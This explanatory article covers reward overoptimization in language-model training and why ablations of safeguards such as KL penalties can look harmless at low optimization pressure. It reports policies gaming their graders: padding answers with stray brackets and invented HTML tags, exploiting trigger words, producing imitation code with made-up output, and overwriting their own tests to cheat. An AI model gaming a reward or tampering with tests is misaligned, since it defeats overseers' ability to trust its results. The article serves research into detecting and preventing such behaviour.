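# Safeguards in AI training that matter only under strong optimization or changed inputs, and how to test for them

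## What does it mean for a safeguard to be load-bearing?

Developers of language models usually finish training by pushing a model toward responses that earn a high score. No score measures exactly what they want, so they add safeguards to stop the model from exploiting the score's errors. They find out whether a safeguard is needed by removing it and training again, but the result can depend on the conditions of the test. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with and without a KL penalty, a safeguard that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. When a fixed rule graded the answers, the model did about equally well either way. When an AI judge graded them instead, the model trained without the penalty collapsed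 and got almost every problem wrong.

Deleting the penalty would have been a mistake, even though the first comparison alone gave decent grounds for it. To see why, one needs to know something about where the scores come from.

### Where the score comes from

There is no formula for helpfulness or tact, so developers estimate them from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, sample two or more responses to each of many thousands of prompts, and ask people which response is better. They then fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is normally a copy of the language model, altered to output a single numerical score for a response.

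The fitting rests on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₀, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

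In the last step, developers optimize the language model against the reward model. They generate responses to a batch of prompts, score them with the reward model, adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeat. The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a fixed model, usually the one that training started from.

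People judged responses from the starting model, so the reward model has been shown to work only on those responses. Optimization then changes the model's responses. Developers can collect new judgements during training, but this is expensive and they often don't.

For some tasks, a short program can replace the reward model while the optimization loop stays the same. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs unit tests. An AI judge is a middle option between a reward model and a program. Developers prompt a language model with the problem, the response and, if they have it, the correct answer, and use the grade it returns as the reward. The judge in the opening case had the correct answer in its prompt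 and graded correctness from 1 to 5.

### Proxy reward and true reward

All of these scores are proxy rewards. The proxy reward is whatever number the training procedure optimizes, and the true reward is what the designers want. Rules are proxies too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a rule that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

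At first the proxy reward and the true reward tend to rise together. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may score well on new prompts, as Lambert notes, but the score no longer tracks the true reward. The behaviour behind overoptimization is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the proxy's errors. Ackermann and colleagues saw one policy raise its grades from the judge by filling its answers with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

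How hard the proxy reward is being pushed is the optimization pressure. Researchers index it by training steps, by the number of samples they draw per prompt, or by how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For that distance they use the KL divergence. Take a response from the policy, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's responses:

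KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y ~ π of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* covers the special case of sampling from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability, so accepting only the best 1% of responses gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

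Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to apply pressure, and it changes no parameters. One draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence has a neat formula, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives in a line. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

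KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It grows logarithmically with n, so optimizing harder with best-of-n soon requires many more samples. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take roughly 60,000 samples per prompt.

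The formula assumes that no two of the n draws are the same response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers, but it is close enough for long free-text responses, where repeats are rare, unless n is enormous.

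### A gold model in place of people

Any test of a safeguard has to measure true reward, and human judgements are expensive to collect, especially when the effects are small and there are many settings to test. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against a proxy alone, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

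One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, and the top response out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold score rises and then falls smoothly enough to fit a curve as the number of responses grows.

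The gold model is a stand-in, and Gao and colleagues state its limits. It captures the gap between a proxy and the labels behind it, but not the gap between those labels and what people intended, as when a labeller picks a response that merely looks right. Reward models also tend to agree with one another, so a proxy may track a gold model more closely than it would track people. Researchers still use the design. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains policies on rewards from weaker graders and scores the results with a "golden verifier", adding that agreement with it does not establish correctness. Where a task has checkable answers, as in the opening case, researchers can use accuracy instead of a gold model.

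### Removing a part

Three safeguards recur in this literature:

- A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, with a weight β that sets its strength.
- A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one, so that a mistake peculiar to one of them counts for less.
- A conservative reward estimate lowers the score of a response where the reward model is uncertain about it.

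The standard way to find out whether such a part matters is an ablation: run the method with the part, run it without, and measure the change. The ablation effect is

true reward with the part − true reward without it,

at a stated optimization pressure and on stated inputs. In practice researchers tend to evaluate a method at one setting of both, its nominal point, and an ablation table with one number per part describes that point and no other.

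In the opening case, the true reward is the percentage of correct answers on test problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Under the rule, the model scored 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it, an ablation effect of −0.5 points. Under the judge, it scored 55.5% and 1.9%, an effect of +53.6 points. The model had scored 37.5% before this training, so optimizing against the judge without the penalty was much worse than not training at all. Strictly speaking, these are ablations of two different methods, because the grader is part of the method, but the effect also changes when the method stays fixed.

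The effect of ablating a safeguard necessarily depends on optimization pressure. Before the first training step, the runs with and without a KL penalty have the same model, so the ablation effect is exactly zero. With best-of-1, there is only one sample to choose, so an ensemble and a single reward model give identical results. Any safeguard that works by altering the optimization will look useless if the optimization is weak enough, however much it matters under stronger optimization.

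Whether a safeguard is load-bearing also depends on the inputs. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model fitted to data in which longer answers were always better, so it favours length everywhere. This does no harm on prompts like those in the data, but it does on a prompt that calls for a one-word answer, and a safeguard against the error would matter only there. Such a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it now receives is called a distribution shift.

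Calling a safeguard load-bearing also requires a threshold for how large the effect of removing it must be. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the mathematics runs with three random seeds only for a smaller model, of 0.5 billion parameters. The standard deviation of that model's accuracy between seeds ranged from 0.3 to 3.8 points across configurations. Given this variation, a difference of half a point means very little, but one of 53.6 points would exceed any sensible threshold. Researchers need to set the threshold before the runs, because choosing it afterwards would let them make most parts look necessary or unnecessary.

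A part is load-bearing if its ablation effect exceeds a margin fixed in advance, at a stated pressure and on stated inputs. A complete claim specifies the margin, pressure, inputs, and models involved, as in "For this 1.5-billion-parameter policy and this judge, at the end of training, the KL penalty is load-bearing on GSM8K test problems with a margin of five points." The part's onset is the lowest pressure at which such a claim becomes true.

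### Never useful, or not yet tested

An ablation effect near zero can mean either that the safeguard does nothing or that nothing went wrong for it to prevent. These look identical in a results table, but the run without the safeguard often shows which is true. In the rule-graded case, the model trained without the KL penalty improved from 37.5% to 72.9% and showed no collapse, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the penalty can prevent one. A slightly negative effect wouldn't settle the question either, because a KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn and may reduce true reward somewhat when there is little to guard against.

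*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a policy against an AI judge that grades without reasoning first, and used a stronger judge as the gold standard. Without a KL penalty, the policy severely hacked the training judge. Reward hacking was similar with KL penalties at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This null result is meaningful evidence that the penalty didn't help in this setup, because training without it produced a failure that it could have prevented.

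Even so, it covers only four weights, one starting policy and one training judge. No finite number of runs can show that a part never helps, but a researcher can report how strong the optimization pressure was, which inputs the test included, and whether the run without the part failed under any of those conditions. If it never failed, the part's value as a safeguard is still untested.

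## Why can removing a safeguard look harmless at first and prove costly later?

The effect of removing a safeguard is the difference in true reward between training with it and training without it. In both cases, true reward rises and falls as optimization pressure increases. The difference starts at zero and can stay small over a wide range of pressure. True reward can even be higher without the safeguard before the safeguard's advantage appears and grows.

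### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found formulas for such curves. They measured pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the true reward of the starting policy to zero. Their gold-model scores then followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how much true reward the optimization gains per unit of distance d, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as the distance grows. Both depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, but a hardly changed with size in reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, with true reward peaking at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b). By d = a/b, the policy is no better than the one it started from.

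Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 responses per prompt, or about 10 nats, and it still held. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very weak optimization. This is a problem because an ablation is most likely to mislead when optimization is weak. They tried versions with a finite slope, but these fitted or extrapolated worse.

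In best-of-n sampling, moving further from the original model soon requires many more samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the training about doubled the distance d, which is the square root of the divergence. The same distance doesn't mean the same optimization pressure in both methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against comparing the two by KL.

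Their formula also gives the value of one safeguard directly. Suppose developers split training into k rounds and fit a new reward model on fresh judgements for each. Suppose too that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds b·d·log k, so a team that tried it on a short run, at d = 0.5, would measure a tenth of the benefit at d = 5. This result comes from a derivation rather than an experiment, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

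### A worked example with invented numbers

Fresh judgements cost money but, in this formula, no true reward. Many safeguards do cost some, because they suppress part of the proxy's useful signal along with its errors. Take best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.20, and suppose a safeguard changes these to a = 0.95 and b = 0.15. These numbers are invented. The ablation effect is

d(0.95 − 0.15·d) − d(1 − 0.20·d) = 0.05·d(d − 1).

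| Responses per prompt | d | True reward without the safeguard | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | +0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | +0.17 |
| 12,500 | 2.90 | 1.22 | +0.28 |

The safeguard's effect is negative up to d = 1, which best-of-n sampling reaches between n = 6 and n = 7. A team that tested only n = 4 would find that the method works slightly better without the safeguard, and would have a reason to remove it. With a margin of 0.1, the safeguard's onset is at d = 2, or about n = 147.

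At that point nothing looks wrong in the unprotected method, because its true reward keeps rising until about 1,400 responses. The safeguard matters long before that reward falls, so anyone who waits for a visible decline would notice the problem after roughly ten times as many samples as necessary.

The downside of this safeguard grows in proportion to d and its benefit in proportion to d², so the benefit eventually outweighs the downside. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the same changes to a and b give an effect of 0.05·d(log d − 1), which turns positive only at d ≈ 2.7, or 7.4 nats instead of 1, so the crossover depends on the optimizer as well as the safeguard.

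The example assumes a safeguard changes the curve's coefficients but not its form. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to different reward models, not to the same method with and without a safeguard. The only safeguard they varied was a KL penalty, and it changed only how far along the curve training went.

A theoretical model of training can also show a safeguard doing harm in one setting and good in another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer and makes random mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training drives the probability of a wrong answer towards 0 if J is positive and towards 1 if J is negative. With a KL penalty, that probability settles somewhere in between. The penalty therefore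 preserves some errors that training would otherwise remove when J is positive, but it prevents total collapse when J is negative. The paper's experiments set the penalty to zero, so they do not test this prediction.

### Noise and extreme errors

A proxy that is merely imprecise can't explain why true reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true reward is then

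mean true reward + (s − mean proxy reward) · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the true reward and the noise in the proxy have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. The other half is noise, but selecting harder still always increases true reward. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, so they concluded that either the noise breaks these assumptions or another kind of error is at work. They think the main cause is that the reward model scores responses far too highly when they are unlike anything in its training data.

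Worthless responses that get the top score can be very rare in the reference policy and still dominate after selection. If one response in 10,000 is like this, best-of-4 will include at least one on 0.04% of prompts, and best-of-10,000 on 63%. Ordinary noise, by contrast, affects even a choice between two responses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the shortfall in a to noise and most of b to extreme errors. If they are right, a safeguard that averages out noise raises a and helps in proportion to d from the start. One that blocks extreme errors lowers b, and its benefit grows with d², so it is easy to miss in a test where d is small.

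Experiments with verifiers make the two kinds of error easier to separate, because researchers can choose which mistakes the verifier makes. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped some of the verifier's verdicts at random. The model started at 12.8% accuracy and reached 20.8% with correct verdicts. It still improved to 14.6% with a verifier that accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones. Training did harm only when the verifier was worse than chance. Accuracy fell to 0.16% when J, the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted, was −0.1.

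In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that a model could learn to trigger. They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before otherwise proper working, and accuracy rose but stopped improving early. When it was "python", they wrote imitation Python code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

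The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and accuracy plateaued. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first but the outcome was worse, probably because the models learned to err in that direction. For triggers such as "python", the outcome depended on how often the model already produced the behaviour and whether responses with that behaviour were better or worse than the model's average.

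Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and likewise concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They add that random errors are harmful in practice too, because they lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty is applied.

Some flaws also never lead to an exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring mistakes in a programming benchmark's test suites and found that close to half of the undeserved reward went to code that was actually wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, these mistakes inflated the training reward but did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on held-out tests barely changed. In a run like that one, a safeguard would have had almost no exploits to prevent.

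### How accepted errors multiply

When a policy learns to trigger a mistake, training rewards the behaviour and makes it more common, which can strengthen the push towards it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when this happens. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training against a verifier.) They sort responses into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H), and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the proxy reward is p and the true reward is p(1 − q).

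For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to nudge the policy's parameters to make that group more common as fast as possible. Under idealized training in infinitely small steps, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The product before the plus sign measures a side effect. It is positive if nudges that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if they do the opposite. The term after the plus sign is never negative, and it contains q because accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share. If the gradients stay the same, a larger share makes the condition easier to meet.

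In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible responses, one from each group, and training adjusts a separate parameter for each. The product is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition becomes q > 1/2. A safeguard that moved q from 0.52 to 0.48 would hardly change accuracy at first, but it would reverse the direction in which q moves. Real networks may not follow this pattern, and the gradients change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

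A growing share of errors doesn't lower true reward immediately either. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the probability of a correct response still goes up, from 0.40 to 0.42. If p then reaches 0.65 and q reaches 0.40, it drops to 0.39. Writing a dot for the rate of change over time, Moya and colleagues show that proxy reward rises while true reward falls at some point in training exactly when

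p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ

at some moment, that is, when the loss from a worsening mix outweighs the gain from more acceptances. In their simulations, correctness improved when q started at 0.1 and declined throughout when it started at 0.5. When q started at 0.3, correctness improved and then declined. Anyone who had stopped that run early would have seen an unprotected policy in good health.

Moya and colleagues also tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had to replace the digits of a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with those two right and earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. As a safeguard, they audited accepted answers for correctness and adjusted each update to make the errors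 they found less likely, without slowing the growth in acceptance. With this safeguard, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The effect of removing the full audit had grown from zero to about 95 percentage points. They had built the exploit into the prompts and the model's preliminary training, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs.

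No one could have told from the training records whether the audit was needed. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some are wrong. If the same training run starts in both cases with the same random choices, the first prompt, the sampled answers and the verdict are identical. The first update is therefore identical, and so is everything after it. Because the complete records match, any alarm that relies on them goes off in both cases or in neither.

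Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the records can't show which ones. If all the correct accepted answers were wrong and all the wrong ones correct, the records would be the same. Any verdict the records led us to on a particular accepted answer would therefore be right in one case and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no automatic correction that uses only the records can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

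This applies to a KL penalty too. Moya and colleagues show that if a policy starts at the reference policy, the penalty keeps the divergence below (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. They also show that the probability of an accepted error can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 5, the most it can change is 22 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't exclude any change. In both cases the penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

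These theorems rule out guarantees, but a guess can still be right through luck or outside information. Someone who knows the task and reads the answers has such information, and would probably have noticed the surplus brackets and invented HTML tags in the mathematics experiment. But an ablation that only compares training rewards with and without a safeguard can't establish whether the safeguard is needed.

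### Sudden onsets

Gao and colleagues' curves bend gradually, which would give a careful team some warning. In earlier experiments, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained other kinds of agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour changed abruptly, which would give less warning.

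One agent controlled cars joining a highway. Its designers wanted short journeys but used the average speed of all traffic as a proxy reward. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the people on the ramp stuck.

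Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in agents that had completed less than 1% of their training and in fully trained ones. The correlation was higher early in training, but in most cases it was still strongly positive in agents that were exploiting the proxy. A high correlation on early samples is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary.

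Larger models don't always bring such jumps. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. But failures can also appear late in training, as several studies in Gupta and Joshi's review show. In one, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A 60-step ablation would have made a safeguard against any of the eight look useless. In another study, policies that could overwrite their own tests tried to cheat, failed, went back to legitimate solutions, and later succeeded in cheating. Chance also affects the outcome. In ten training runs that used the same yes-or-no judge and differed only in their random seed, five collapsed.

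### Three reasons for a null result

If removing a safeguard changes nothing, there are three likely explanations, and each predicts something different about what would make the safeguard matter.

The safeguard may be a constraint that the policy never reaches. Common reinforcement learning algorithms use clipping, which limits the incentive to change a response's probability by more than, say, 20% in one round of updates. Rad and colleagues show that with small enough steps, clipping has no first-order effect on training, because the changes stay within the limit. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with randomly flipped rewards in which restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points. Researchers can log how many updates hit the limit to see whether clipping is affecting training.

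Alternatively, the safeguard may always be active but have almost nothing to correct, because the proxy is accurate on the responses that the policy currently produces. In Moya and colleagues' audit, for example, the correction is exactly zero if the policy produces no accepted errors. It becomes large only when stronger optimization or different prompts move the policy to responses that the proxy gets wrong.

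Removing a safeguard may also look harmless because another part of the method has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that already discourages large changes between successive policies and so slows drift from the reference policy. PPO still does this when the explicit KL penalty is removed. Removing both constraints might therefore show the penalty's value even if stronger optimization alone does not.

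### Upper limits

Removing a safeguard can also seem to make no difference when optimization is so strong that the method fails even with the safeguard. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where the flaw had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten brought the models close to normal accuracy. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. In that case, comparing models trained with and without the one-in-ten safeguard only at the end of training would show almost no difference, because both would have collapsed, even though the safeguard had helped for a while.

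Similarly, the audit correction reduces the number of accepted errors only while it discourages them more strongly than the verifier encourages them. If the verifier's effect grows and the correction's doesn't, errors still spread, though more slowly than they would without it.

A large ablation effect doesn't prove that a safeguard is sufficient, either. In the invented example, the protected policy has fallen back to its starting level by d ≈ 6.3. At d = 7 the ablation effect is still large, at +2.1, but the protected policy scores −0.7, which is worse than before training. Researchers therefore need to compare the protected run with the starting policy as well as with the unprotected run.

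The KL penalties made no difference against the AI judge that graded without reasoning first. At all four weights, the optimization pressure may have been too strong for the penalties to help, or they may not help in that setting at any level of pressure. Measuring true reward earlier in those runs, before the policies had fully learned to exploit the judge, would help to show which explanation is right.

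## When does the KL penalty matter?

The KL penalty is the usual defence against reward hacking, but published ablations conflict on whether it has any effect. In one experiment with an AI judge, a penalty with a weight of 0.05 prevented a collapse in accuracy, while in another the same weight did not stop a policy from hacking its judge. Part of the conflict comes from what the penalty requires of a policy, which we can calculate exactly.

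### What the penalty asks for

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize

J(π) = E over y ~ π of r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

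J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π_β.

The weight β determines how much a difference in reward changes the odds between two responses. If one response scores a point higher than another, the odds of getting it rather than the other grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A weight that worked in one experiment may therefore be far too strong or too weak in another where rewards are scaled differently.

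The right weight also depends on how good the reference policy is. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference policy is correct with probability A. Under π_β, the probability of a correct response is

A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β)).

Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% accuracy requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

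With rewards of this kind, the penalty could be useful even if the grader never made a mistake. A policy that always gives the same correct response earns the same reward as one that gives many different correct responses. As β approaches zero, π_β approaches the reference policy with its wrong responses removed, so the correct responses keep their relative frequencies. An ablation that measures accuracy on one response per problem would miss this benefit.

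Real policies may not reach the distribution the formula gives, because they can't represent every distribution. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three-symbol sequences and earns a reward when the first and last symbols match. The model sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it can't learn the rule directly. With β = 0.2, the best policy the optimizer found put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. A penalty that is too weak can therefore fail to preserve the variety in the formula's distribution.

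### A substitute for stopping early

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough. Gao and colleagues studied what happens before then. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using penalties of different weights. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. It only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have. Because the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, they left it out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

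A penalty like this can still matter when training runs for a fixed number of steps. Suppose true reward follows the reinforcement learning curve R(d) = d(a − b·log d), with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the penalty halts the policy at d = 2, where the true reward is 1.31. The two policies are equally good until the unpenalized run reaches d = 2. Its reward then peaks at 1.36 at d = 2.7, where the ablation effect (the reward lost by removing the penalty) is slightly negative. Its reward is back to 1.31 by d = 3.5 and falls to 0.62 by d = 6, where the effect is +0.68.

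The KL penalty would help someone who sees only the proxy reward during training, because they can't tell when true reward peaks and the penalty would limit the damage from training past that point. Picking a good β without measuring true reward is also difficult, though. Someone who can measure true reward during training could stop near the peak and wouldn't need the penalty.

An ablation can test whether the penalty improves the result after a given amount of training, or whether it improves the result at a given distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found no benefit at a given distance, but they warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

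Ackermann and colleagues report results that are hard to explain by early stopping alone. They trained policies of three sizes to follow general instructions, using reward models fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The same model judged how often each policy's responses beat a set of reference responses. Adding a KL penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. They stopped the runs early according to win rate during training, so if the penalty had only been a substitute for early stopping, the policies trained without it should have done about as well.

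The comparison is slightly biased towards the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues tried two to five values of β for each model size and reported the best. The win rate with the penalty also varied widely, from 25.1% to 38.5%, when they repeated the whole procedure at 1.5 billion parameters, including fitting a new reward model. They don't report the win rate without the penalty for each repeat, so it is unclear how stable the 5.9-point gain is. The gains look larger for larger policies, but the amount of preference data and the length of training also differed.

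### Why developers dropped it when rules grade the answers

In 2025, several teams that trained models to reason left out the KL penalty. One of them published DAPO, a recipe for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), summarizes the argument in DAPO and similar work: models naturally move far from their starting point as they learn to reason at length, so penalizing that movement would hold back the change that training is meant to produce.

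Ackermann and colleagues say the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also removed the penalty for a similar reason, to let the policy deviate further from the base model. The developers of Kimi K2 kept it to make training more stable. Dropping the penalty also saves some computation, since it requires running the reference policy on every response.

The argument is reasonable when a rule makes few mistakes, because there is little reward hacking to prevent. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using a rule that checked the final answer. Lower β led to higher accuracy during training. On a separate set of 500 problems, the model scored 64.0% with β = 0.05 and 61.4% with β = 0.1.

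### The same penalty under a rule and under a judge

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on grade-school mathematics show how much the grader matters. They trained policies of two sizes, using a rule as the grader in some runs and an AI judge in others, and kept the rest of the task the same. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Policy | Grader | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty | Ablation effect |
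|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | −7.9 |
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | +3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | +53.6 |

With a margin of five points, the penalty is needed in only one of the four cases. For the smaller policy under a rule, the penalty caused a loss of 7.9 points. That is about eleven times the standard error over three random seeds, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 3.5 points under the judge is only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be noise.

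The harm under the rule may reflect the chosen weight more than KL penalties in general. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for these runs and used 0.05, a conservative value from their reward-model experiments. Even at that weight, the formula for the best policy doesn't predict a large loss, because a correct answer earned two points, which would multiply its odds by e^40. The penalty probably slowed learning instead, and the smaller policy had much more to learn. If so, the loss would shrink with longer training, and an ablation that ended at one fixed step would exaggerate the penalty's harm.

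A policy could also exploit the rule, because correctness earned up to two points while format earned up to three, through checks on tags, whitespace and whether the answer was a whole number. Without any safeguard, the smaller policy optimized format at the expense of the mathematics. The penalty didn't fix this, since accuracy was lower with it.

The same 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored both sizes of policy, but only the larger policy ended up below its starting accuracy. The smaller policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. The larger policy may have been better at finding the judge's weaknesses. But Ackermann and colleagues ran each of the larger policy's configurations only once, and other researchers have seen identical setups collapse with some random seeds and not others. The size of the 53.6-point effect is therefore less certain than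 the fact that a collapse can happen.

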